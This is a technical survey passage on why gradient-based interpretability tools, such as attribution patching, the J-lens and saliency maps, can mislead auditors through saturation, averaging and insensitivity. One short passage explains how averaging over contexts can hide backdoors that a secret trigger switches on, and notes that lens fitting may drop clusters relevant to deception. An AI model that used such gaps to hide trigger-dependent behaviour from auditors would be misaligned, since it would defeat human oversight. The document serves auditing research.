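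The choice of baseline matters here too. *FlyHack* (2026) tested both kinds of score on a model of a fly's visual system in which researchers could measure the effect of every connection. It compared three interventions: setting a connection to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The important connections ranked highly with every baseline, but the size of a score was meaningful only for the intervention that matched its baseline. An auditor can't use a score calculated against zero to estimate how much would change if the connection were set to its average.

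Integrating along a path did not always help either. *FlyHack* took the 20 most important connections for each of 20 combinations of model and behavior, and counted how many were missing from each method's top 40. With averages as the baseline, integrated gradients missed 127 and ordinary attribution patching missed 72. About half of the missed connections were inhibitory.

### Replacing gradients with ablations

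Some researchers have stopped using gradients to decide which parts of a network matter, because gradients can be unreliable. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights, not its activations, into components, so that only a few are needed for any one input. An early version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradients to estimate which components an input needed, kept the top few and trained those to reproduce the network's output. The paper suggests that using gradients may have made the method fragile, because they become unreliable when, for example, a softmax saturates. If the gradients underestimated a component's importance, it would be left out of the training step that should have shaped it.

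In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) stopped using gradient attributions to measure a component's importance. They argued that these attributions often approximate causal importance poorly, and cited the failure of some saliency maps on basic sanity checks. They instead defined importance by *ablation* (reducing or removing a component). A component is unimportant on an input if ablating it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant components, doesn't change the output.

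Testing every combination is impossible, so a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component. The method multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A component with a g of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with a g of 0 may be removed completely. Training raises g when these changes cause errors in the output, and a penalty on large values of g lowers it. Training still uses gradients to adjust the networks, but the method judges importance by changes of every size, including ones large enough to move the model off a plateau.

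The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that were too difficult for the earlier method. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the form of the components and removed a sensitive setting, so not all of the improvement can be credited to dropping gradients.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to a real but small language model with 67 million parameters, replacing random ablations with ones chosen adversarially to damage the output. Random ablations might rarely hit the combination that reveals a redundant pair, such as x₁ and x₂ in the function above, whereas an adversarial search looks for it. The paper still uses gradient attributions to graph how the components interact, despite the known problems with these attributions. Gradients are hard to replace when the number of possible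 interactions is very large.

### Flat regions in the residual stream

Saturation could be limited to a few attention heads or affect the model's response as a whole. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined the second possibility in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and ran the rest of the forward pass. They measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value at 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

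When the two prompts differed in meaning, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts differed only in using "mist" or "dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains *stable regions*, where the output is nearly constant, separated by sharp boundaries.

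For small α, the output moves a distance of about α‖J(B − A)‖, where J is the true Jacobian at A. A flat start therefore means the derivative toward B is small, even though moving all the way to B changes the output a lot. So a pointwise derivative at a real activation will tend to underestimate the effect of replacing that activation with an unrelated one. This fits Nanda's observation that attribution patching works badly for the whole residual stream.

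Training creates the stable regions. In randomly initialized models the curves were nearly straight, and with more training they became steeper in the middle. They were also steeper in larger models, based on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, though Gemma models were an exception. If the trend with model size continues, saturation will be more of a problem in frontier models than in the small ones researchers usually test.

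Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a ReLU-type network is exactly linear. Crossing one boundary between stable regions switched hundreds or thousands of gates on or off. So a network can change its exact linear formula many times while its output barely changes.

The experiments replaced entire activations, which is a large intervention, so they provide little evidence about small pieces such as one attention head. Most of the measurements also come from the first layer. At the seventh layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

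### How far steering stays linear

Adding a steering vector is usually a smaller change than replacing an activation, but the slope may still fail to predict its effect. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a limit from the next terms of the Taylor series. Let a, b and c be the first, second and third derivatives of the loss along a steering vector. Adding the vector with strength α changes the loss by approximately

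aα + bα²/2 + cα³/6

The linear prediction is the first term. The sizes of the other two together stay below a fraction τ of it as long as

|b|α/2 + |c|α²/6 ≤ τ|a|

The largest α that satisfies this is the *linear radius*, and the post uses τ = 0.5 by default. For the attention weight of 0.999, a, b and c all have magnitudes of about 0.001, which gives a radius of about 0.8. The patch in the example lowered the score by 7, almost nine times the radius.

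The post compares the formula with measurements on eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven methods for finding directions. The correlation between the predicted and measured radius ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At a strength of 1, a common default, a test of linearity failed on 92 percent of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. Attribution patching captured 23 to 47 percent of the true effect at this strength. Saturation would produce such underestimates, but so can other kinds of curvature.

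Different methods produce vectors of different lengths, so a strength of 1 changes the activations by different amounts, and the 92 percent depends on the methods tested. Steering can still work beyond the linear radius, where the slope no longer predicts its effect. In the post, using the radius to choose the strength for making a model forget dangerous knowledge gave a worse result than the usual strength, which was 3 to 54 times larger than the radius.

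Curvature can also make the output respond too strongly. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector. For a steering vector v, vᵀHv measures how quickly the slope changes along v. They calculated the most and least curved directions for 36 combinations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviors and three layers. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature they found ranged from 50 to 3,727.

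Only 1 to 5 percent of a typical steering vector's squared length lay in the 15 most curved directions, but that can be enough to account for most of the curvature along the vector. For example, if 3 percent of the squared length lies in directions with 100 times the curvature of the rest, those directions contribute about three quarters of the total. Removing the 15 directions from the steering vector reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4, while the cosine between the old and new vectors stayed above 0.97.

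Steering with the highly curved part alone moved behavior the wrong way on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the combination. Removing this part improved generated text in all 25 combinations tested. Azizi and colleagues explain that the later layers amplify small steps along these directions erratically from input to input.

### Can a J-lens readout saturate?

The J-lens reads an activation h without taking a derivative at h. A token's score rises with the product v_w·h (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026), so adding αu to h adds α(v_w·u) to the product, however large α is. The final normalization makes the displayed logits level off when α is very large, but it doesn't change the ranking.

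The lens therefore avoids the ordinary form of saturation. If a concept acts through the attention head from the earlier example, whose weight is 0.999 on the current prompt, a pointwise derivative would almost miss it. But if the weight was 0.5 in half of the contexts used to fit the lens and 0.999 in the other half, the lens's average slope is about 0.125, and the concept can still score highly.

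But the response can be saturated in those other contexts too, and a context where it is flat adds almost nothing to the average. If the response is flat in nearly every context, the lens vector will be too short, and averaging over more text won't help.

This could happen to a concept that works like a switch. Suppose the attention score is 7 when the concept is present and −7 when it is absent. The weight is then about 0.999 or 0.001, and the slope is about 0.0009 in both cases, so the average slope over any mixture of contexts is also 0.0009. But going from −7 to 7 raises the weight by 0.998, or 0.071 per unit of score, so the averaged derivative is too small by a factor of nearly 80. Integrated gradients would get this right because its path passes through the middle scores, where the weight changes quickly. The J-lens averages only over activations that real text produces, which in this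 example never include those scores.

Stable regions make saturation more plausible, because typical activations of unrelated prompts lay on plateaus with a steep boundary between them. The smoother curves at the seventh layer suggest that the problem may be milder in the middle of the network, where the J-lens works best. A saturated concept would be missing from the lists or rank too low. Saturation might help explain why swaps of number words failed on Sonnet 4.5, but that experiment can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

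The J-lens can also make the opposite error. If the model's response to a concept is flat on the current prompt but steep in most other contexts, the concept can rank high even though a moderate change in it wouldn't affect the output here. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the concept is driving the output. Averaging across contexts can also distort slopes in other ways, even without saturation.

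Saturation can return when researchers reduce the lens's list of tokens to a single number. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests 22 such numbers. Each is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a group of related tokens, averaged over layers 24 to 58. Unlike the products v_w·h, this logarithm cannot exceed zero, so it can barely rise once a group holds nearly all the probability.

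### The dose-response test

One can test whether saturation affects a result by comparing the predicted and measured effects of changes of increasing size. Pharmacologists call such a comparison a *dose-response curve*. Let h be the original activation, Δ a change of natural size and ε a fraction between 0 and 1. The derivative predicts that the output f will change by ε∇f(h)·Δ, which is linear in ε. The measured change is f(h + εΔ) − f(h), which requires one forward pass for each value of ε.

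For the attention weight that starts at 0.999, the test gives the following results:

| Fall in the score | Predicted fall in the weight | Measured fall in the weight | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000105 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 26 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.52 | 75 |

If the ratio isn't close to 1 at the smallest doses, the derivative is wrong or modified, or rounding errors have obscured the effect. The dose at which the ratio leaves a chosen range, such as 0.5 to 1.5, shows how far the auditor can rely on the slope. A ratio far above 1 at full size indicates a plateau near the starting point. A ratio that falls toward zero indicates that the output levels off later, and a negative ratio means that the slope has the wrong sign for a change of that size.

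The natural size of the change depends on the measure. For attribution patching, Δ is the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts. For a steering vector, a reasonable choice is the range of h·v across ordinary text, because larger changes test the model in states it may never enter. The test should also cover both signs of the change, since a plateau may lie on only one side.

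A curve for a single component can miss redundancy. In the two-input function at (1, 1), lowering x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the measured curve is flat and matches the slope of zero. Lowering both inputs together leaves the output at 1 until each reaches 0.5, after which the output falls to 0. The auditor should therefore also change groups of components that could substitute for one another.

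Testing components with low scores is just as important. If there are too many to test individually, the auditor can draw curves for random groups of them, as in the diagnostic for AtP*.

For the J-lens, the comparison needs two predictions, one from the pointwise derivative of the token's logit on the current prompt and one from the lens vector, which predicts that the score before normalization will change by εv_w·Δ. The measured output should be the quantity the lens approximates, which is the token's score in the final residual stream, averaged over the current and later positions. If the pointwise slope is near zero but the full-sized change has about the effect the lens vector predicts, averaging over the contexts used to fit the lens has avoided saturation on that prompt. If both predictions are far too small, those contexts were probably saturated too.

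## What averaging over contexts repairs and what it hides

Saturation makes a derivative too small. A derivative can also be erratic, with a different size or sign at two nearly identical inputs, and the usual remedy is to average. The J-lens averages over a thousand different texts. This removes erratic variation, but it also removes everything else that differs from text to text, including some differences that are part of how the model works.

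### Noisy gradients

Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which can drop from 11 to almost −9 when x moves by 0.003.

Deep ReLU networks have a similar problem, because every ReLU can put a bend in the function. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues named it *shattered gradients* in 2017, and found that in a plain deep network, the gradients at different inputs become less alike as depth increases, until they resemble random noise. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow this considerably. A transformer's residual stream is a chain of skip connections, so its gradients should be less shattered than those of a plain network of the same depth.

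SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise ε added, gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)]

In the example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes the sine's contribution and leaves a slope of 1. That slope predicts the effect of raising x by 0.1 well, but it can be far off for smaller changes. Raising x from 0 to 0.001 raises the output by about 0.0094, more than nine times the predicted amount.

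Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle in gradient maps reflects sharp changes in the network's own function rather than noise. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend. On four image collections, sharper bends gave grainier maps. If the speckle shows that the network reacts to fine detail, a method that removes it describes a smoother network than the real one. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two networks' gradients the *explanation gap*.

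They estimate the gap by measuring how much a method changes the graininess of the map. SmoothGrad reduced graininess by 27 percent for an ordinary ReLU network, but by only about 3 percent for one trained with smoother ReLUs. For two standard classifiers of everyday photos, it reduced graininess by about 6 percent in a convolutional network and less than 1 percent in a transformer. Grad-CAM roughly halved graininess in the same convolutional network.

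These numbers measure how much detail a method removes, but not whether that detail mattered. Two equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels, and the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Still, a smoother map is easier to read partly because it leaves out some of what the network does.

### Noise around one input and variation between texts

SmoothGrad averages gradients close to the input it explains. In the toy network y = h², symmetric noise around h = 5 leaves the average slope at 10, the true slope at that point. The J-lens averages the slopes at activations of 1, 3 and 5 to get 6, then applies that slope to every activation.

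In a transformer, the final residual stream depends on the rest of the text as well as on the activation h, so the function F_c(h) also changes with the context c. SmoothGrad averages slopes of one function at neighboring points, while the J-lens averages slopes of many functions at points that may be far apart. The text under audit may not resemble any of the texts used in that average.

Averaging over 1,000 texts shrinks gradient noise about thirtyfold if the noise is independent from one text to the next. It shrinks real effects just as much if they vary in the same way. Whether that is a loss depends on what the mean Jacobian estimates, and researchers have proposed two answers.

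### The mean Jacobian as a least-squares slope

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, by Yan, Ding and colleagues, relates the mean Jacobian to linear regression. Let f(h) be the final residual stream, averaged over the current and later positions, as a function of the activation h. The best linear prediction of f from h, in the least-squares sense, has the slope matrix

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This formula contains no derivatives.

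Integration by parts connects it to the mean Jacobian. Let p(h) be the probability density of the activations. If f(h)p(h) goes to zero far from the center, then for output i and coordinate j,

E[∂f_i/∂h_j] = ∫ (∂f_i/∂h_j) p dh = −∫ f_i (∂p/∂h_j) dh = −E[f_i s_j]

where s = ∇log p is a vector that points toward denser regions of activation space. The average slope therefore depends on how the output's values line up with the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives

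E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

For normally distributed activations, the mean Jacobian is exactly the least-squares slope. This is the matrix form of the identity cov(H, Y) = Σγ.

For any other smooth distribution, let r(h) be the difference between s(h) and the normal formula. The error is then exactly

W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

The difference between the mean derivative and the least-squares slope vanishes if the activations are normally distributed or if f is linear. Otherwise it can be large. In the toy network y = h², suppose that nine activations out of ten are 1 and the tenth is 11. The derivative is 2 at each of the nine and 22 at the tenth, so its mean is 4. The least-squares line runs from (1, 1) to (11, 121) and has a slope of 12.

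The attention head that works like a switch is another such case. The slope of the line through its two states is nearly 80 times its mean slope. If its scores were normally distributed, some would fall in the middle, where the response is steep, and the two slopes would agree. Saturation in the J-lens is thus one form of the error that Yan and colleagues derived.

On Qwen3-8B, they found that this error and the error from using a linear map at all both shrink toward the end of the network. They suggest that this explains why the J-lens produces poor lists in early layers.

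The derivation treats the later states as a function of h alone, but they also depend on activations at other positions, which often carry related information. Suppose the output is h + 2c, where c is an activation at another position that always equals h in ordinary text. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the least-squares slope of the output on h is 3, even if both activations are normally distributed. An averaged derivative gives 1, which is the value an auditor needs to know what h itself does. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so it would tend toward 3, which may partly explain why it jumps ahead to the answer.

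### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from normally distributed, because a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' error formula already allows for this. The disagreement is about whether the error is small enough for the least-squares interpretation to be useful.

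Ostrow and colleagues also point out that a mean Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose that in half of all contexts the Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and that in the other half it does the reverse. Each Jacobian scales one coordinate ten times as much as the other, but their mean scales both by 0.55. To test this in practice, they computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models, on prompts ranging from Swahili encyclopedia articles to computer code and recipes. In plots of the matrices' main properties, the mean lay apart from the individual Jacobians.

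Their alternative is a formula for how strongly the lens matrix J responds to a direction. Let v be a vector of length 1 in activation space, and let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from an activation in context c to the final residual stream τ tokens later. Then

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The three factors are:

- The *magnitude* a(v) is the average length of K(c, τ)v, which is the size of the response regardless of which way it points.
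- The *lag coherence* ρ_τ(v) is 1 if the response within a text points the same way at every later token, and it falls toward 0 if the response keeps changing direction.
- The *context coherence* ρ_c(v) is the same kind of ratio for different texts: the length of the overall mean response divided by the average length of each text's mean response.

A direction that produces the same response of size 3 in every text has a strength of 3. Another direction might produce a response of size 10 that points the opposite way in 40 percent of texts. Its context coherence is 0.2 and its strength is 2, so the lens ranks it below the first direction, even though its effect in any one text is more than three times as large.

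The formula holds for any network, because multiplying the three definitions cancels everything but ‖Jv‖, but how the factors behave in real models needs testing. Ostrow and colleagues fitted J-lenses for the same four models (2 to 14 billion parameters) on 512 Wikipedia articles, then measured the factors of each lens's 50 strongest directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, and these directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. The directions in which activations vary most showed no such order, though their magnitudes were surprisingly large.

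The formula has no term for how much the activations vary along v. A direction can therefore dominate the lens while explaining almost none of the variance, which is consistent with the small share of variance that Gurnee and colleagues found in the J-space.

### Effects that cancel and effects that are rare

Suppose a feature raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The feature affects the logit in every context, but its mean slope is zero, so the token's lens score stays the same however active the feature is. A feature for "this statement is false" might work this way, making "no" more likely after "Is that true?" and less likely after "Is that false?"

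Effects can also cancel within a text if the response changes sign from one later token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave instead of equally, which preserves responses that alternate at the wave's frequency. These lenses worked as predicted on small models trained on an artificial task.

The same task provides some evidence about how often cancellation happens. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from three hidden variables. For one variable, a key in the preceding token reversed the meaning of the observation half the time. An ideal predictor has a context coherence of exactly 0 for this variable, but the transformers' coherence was much higher. They may have learned to correct for the key and then handle the result the same way in every context. A language model could likewise work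 out that the answer is "no" and represent that, and then the effect on the word "no" would no longer change sign. This is reassuring, but a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task is very different from a frontier model.

Rare effects disappear for a different reason. Suppose a feature raises a logit by 10, but only in texts containing a certain phrase, which occurs in one text out of 10,000. Over a very large corpus, the mean slope is 0.001. A corpus of 1,000 texts has a 90 percent chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the mean is 0.

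Averaging over contexts can hide *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. If the trigger is absent from the prompt under audit, the behavior may leave no trace in the activations, so no readout of them will help. If the trigger is present and the model represents its plan with ordinary concepts, the J-lens can still work, because the direction for "fraud" makes the model say "fraud" in many ordinary texts. The dangerous case is a direction that affects the output only when the trigger is present. Even if the auditor has the right prompt and the direction is strongly active, the lens multiplies the activation by a matrix computed from texts in which that direction didn't affect the output, so it can miss the direction.

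### Repairs to the average

Yan and colleagues examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the mean. They define the *energy* of a pair as the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the energy. Many of these pairs connect a position to itself or its near neighbors, and others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

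They then refitted the lens for Qwen3-8B using only high-energy pairs. For each prompt, they counted the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs used to fit the lens | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50 percent by energy | 18.6 |
| Top 20 percent | 22.1 |
| Top 10 percent | 22.0 |
| Top 1 percent | 16.5 |
| Only pairs of a position with itself | 17.1 |
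| All except those pairs | 15.0 |

The largest gain was on multilingual prompts, where the count rose from 40 to 48. On two-step questions, using the top 20 percent of pairs did no better than using all of them. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished. Selecting by size also keeps any pair whose Jacobian is large because it is noisy.

The *R-lens* instead changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. It treats the divisors that normalize the residual stream as constants. In the feedforward parts, it simplifies the slope of the activation function and halves the gradient where the network multiplies two transformed copies of the input. It leaves attention unchanged. In the toy network, where y = h × h, the halving rule would reduce the slope at h = 5 from 10 to 5, the same slope that freezing one factor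 gives. These changes are meant to stop errors from compounding over many layers, so they should help most far from the output.

The R-lens gives better readings of the early layers. At the word "Verona", for example, it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. So some of the J-lens's early lists are poor because of the method, not because the layers contain nothing to read. The smallest models showed no such improvement. The R-lens also doesn't use the true derivative, so its scores no longer predict the effect of a small change, even on average.

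Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine this backward pass with a different way of averaging. They found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt a mean that weights all positions equally. Their *J++ lens* sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a mean Jacobian J_i for each cluster, and adds these up with learned weights:

J⁺⁺ = Σ_i w_i J_i

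*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes eight clusters. Their weights, which can be negative, are those that best bring out the intermediate step in questions where researchers already know it, such as the heart in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor lists. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens shows intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to compare models before and after further training, they found that the J-lens tended to raise the same unrelated tokens at many layers and that the J++ lens did not.

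The J++ lens still uses a single matrix per layer, so it can't represent effects that change sign between contexts. Suppose a feature has a slope of 1 in one cluster and −1 in another. Averaging the two with equal weights gives zero. Dropping the second cluster gives 1, which is right for the first cluster but has the wrong sign for the second. Reading each activation with its own cluster's Jacobian would keep both effects, but the J++ lens uses the clusters only for fitting.

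The learned weights also introduce a human judgment about which lists are good. Factual questions with one hidden step are a sensible standard for factual reasoning, but fitting the weights to them gives no reason to keep a cluster that matters only for deception or a rare trigger, and an auditor cannot tell whether the fitting discarded one. The family of lenses has grown quickly, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends the benchmark WorkspaceBench for comparing them. A benchmark with known answers will also miss the loss of such clusters unless it includes cases where they matter.

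### Distance and looped transformers

The further a layer is from the output, the more the remaining computation depends on the prompt, and the more the Jacobians of different prompts cancel when averaged. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this with the size of the mean Jacobian, scaled so that the identity matrix has size 1. In Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, the mean's size was 1.24 one layer before the target. Jacobians for single prompts near the target had sizes of 1.3 to 1.5, so little had canceled. More than 48 layers from the target, the mean's size fell to between 0.13 and 0.3.

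Such a weak average can still be useful. In Qwen3.6-27B, a mean Jacobian spanning 39 layers predicted the model's next token only 2 percent of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it carried the concept "Italy", which the prompt never names. Wang and Reid explain that averaging preserves the few directions that the prompts' Jacobians share, while the rest cancel.

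In *looped transformers*, which pass the text through the same layers several times, such directions can be lost. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and its training makes the state at the end of each loop directly readable as a next-token prediction. A lens fitted to the final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed "Italy" from the second loop onward. The average across a loop boundary scored better on overall measures than the one in Qwen, yet it did not carry the concept across. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into something close to a token prediction, which the next loop re-encodes nonlinearly.

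Huginn, another looped model, has a block of four layers that ran 16 times in these experiments. A lens for Huginn works only for the last one or two repetitions before its target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, four lenses with different targets each ranked "Tokyo" highest shortly before their own target. An auditor with a single lens could conclude that the model represents Tokyo only at the end, although the concept is readable from the second repetition on.

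Wang and Reid also tested whether averaged Jacobians can be chained. For one prompt, the Jacobian across two consecutive stretches of the network is the product of the Jacobians for each stretch. This doesn't always hold for averages. If both stretches have a slope of 1 in the same half of contexts and −1 in the other half, the combined slope is always 1, but the product of the two means is 0. Wang and Reid compared the directly computed mean with the product of means, using a cosine that equals 1 when the two matrices are proportional. It was 0.94 to 1.00 at Ouro's loop boundaries, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. So in Qwen, and especially in Huginn, part of the effect on the output depends on how distant layers vary together across contexts, and averaging each step separately loses that part.

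### Comparing contexts and corpora

An auditor can find what the average hides by comparing it with the individual gradients it was computed from. For a token w and a context c, let g_c be the gradient of w's score in the final residual stream with respect to the activation, averaged over the current and later positions. The lens vector v_w is essentially the mean of g_c over the corpus. Computing g_c for one token takes one backward pass per context, whereas a full Jacobian takes thousands.

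For a feature with direction u, the slope in each context is g_c·u. Four kinds of feature give the following results:

| Effect on the token's score | Mean slope | Mean size of the slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in every context | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 in half of all contexts, −1 in the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +10 in one context out of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

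The second and fourth features have the same mean slope but different mean sizes. A mean slope much smaller than the mean size is a sign of cancellation. This comparison doesn't detect the third feature, because its slopes never have opposite signs and its context coherence is therefore 1. Only the slope in the rare context reveals it, so the auditor needs to measure slopes on the prompt under investigation as well as on a sample of ordinary text.

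A single slope may be erratic, so averaging as SmoothGrad does is appropriate here. The auditor can average g_c over paraphrases of the prompt or over small random changes to the activation, and compare the result with v_w. If g_c·u is consistently large across the paraphrases while v_w·u is near zero, the lens is missing something specific to this context. If v_w·u is large and g_c·u is near zero, either the concept isn't affecting the token here or the response is saturated. Measuring the effect of a realistically sized change will show which.

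The second comparison is between lenses fitted to different corpora, such as encyclopedia articles, conversations, code and transcripts of AI agents using tools. The auditor applies each lens to the same activation and counts how many of the top 25 tokens the lenses have in common. Some disagreement comes from the limited sample, so the auditor uses the disagreement between two lenses fitted to separate halves of one corpus as a baseline. Any disagreement beyond that baseline means the token lists depend on the choice of corpus.

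Wang and Reid fitted each lens to 1,000 passages and checked that the running mean had nearly stopped changing. This shows that the average has settled for one corpus, but a different corpus could still give a different average. Adding more text of the same kind wouldn't test for that.

The choice of corpus deserves more attention. Yan and colleagues, Wang and Reid, Petrowitsch and colleagues, and Ostrow and colleagues all fitted their lenses to Wikipedia articles. These articles contain few instructions and no tool calls or conversations with an AI assistant, the contexts auditors care about most. Ostrow and colleagues found that the strongest directions stayed coherent on other kinds of English prose, but they say it is unclear how fitting to a different corpus would change the lens.

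If "leverage" appears only with a lens fitted to agent transcripts, the model may use that direction differently when it acts as an agent, or the lens may simply favor words that are common in such transcripts. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by applying the same lens to unrelated activations. If the word ranks high there too, its appearance is weak evidence about the prompt under audit.

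## Insensitivity to the model: the randomization tests

A lens can give the same list of words whichever corpus it is fitted to and still depend very little on what the model has learned. One of the best-known tests of saliency maps checks for this problem by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it contains no information about those weights and can't show what the network learned.

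### Randomizing weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One, the *model randomization test*, compares the trained network's map of an image with the map of the same image after the network's weights are randomized. The *cascading* version randomizes the layers one after another, starting at the output, until no learned weights are left. The *independent* version randomizes one layer at a time while the others keep their learned weights, which shows which layers a map depends on.

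"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photos, in 17 steps. It also ran the tests on a small convolutional network and a plain feedforward network, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

The tests used four measures to compare the two maps. The first was the rank correlation between their pixel scores, and the second was the same correlation between the scores' absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the maps.

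Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same in every network, even when all the weights were random.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of a bird remained visible after many more layers were randomized, and the maps still scored as similar on measures that ignore signs. Someone looking at the maps could easily have missed that the network no longer worked.

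The *label randomization test* checks whether a method's maps change when a network is trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. These networks had memorized their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave clearly different maps for them than for networks trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM's maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed but the shape of the digit remained.

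An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to the maps that failed. People expect a classifier to use the edges of an object, so a map that merely traces them seems to confirm that the classifier works properly.

### Why some maps did not change

The insensitivity of gradient times input comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the trained network's gradient is (1, −2, 3, −1). The scores are 0, 0, 15 and −5. If random weights change the gradient to (2, 1, −3, 1), the scores become 0, 0, −15 and 5. A map of absolute values is the same in both cases, although the gradients match only in the size of their last two entries.

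*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input by leaving that step out of integrated gradients. Without it, the maps of a randomized Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half that of the full method.

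The full method also passed on text. Randomizing a BERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative gave a typical cosine close to zero between the old and new scores, with or without the multiplication. A token's score sums the products over all dimensions of its embedding, so positive and negative terms can cancel. In the example with four pixels, the sum changes from 10 to −10 even though the absolute values stay the same.

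Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure has a different cause. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explained in 2020 how a modified backward pass can lose information about the later layers. Suppose that a backward pass multiplies repeatedly by a matrix with no negative entries, such as

M = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Starting from (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, five multiplications give (122, 121) and (121, 122). The two classes began with perpendicular vectors and ended with almost the same one. Products of many such matrices generally keep only one direction, so whatever the later layers send back, the map at the input looks much the same.

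Sixt and colleagues proved this for backward rules that use only nonnegative matrices. Guided backpropagation instead discards negative values at each ReLU, but in their experiments it was just as insensitive to the later layers. An ordinary gradient keeps both positive and negative values and doesn't collapse in this way.

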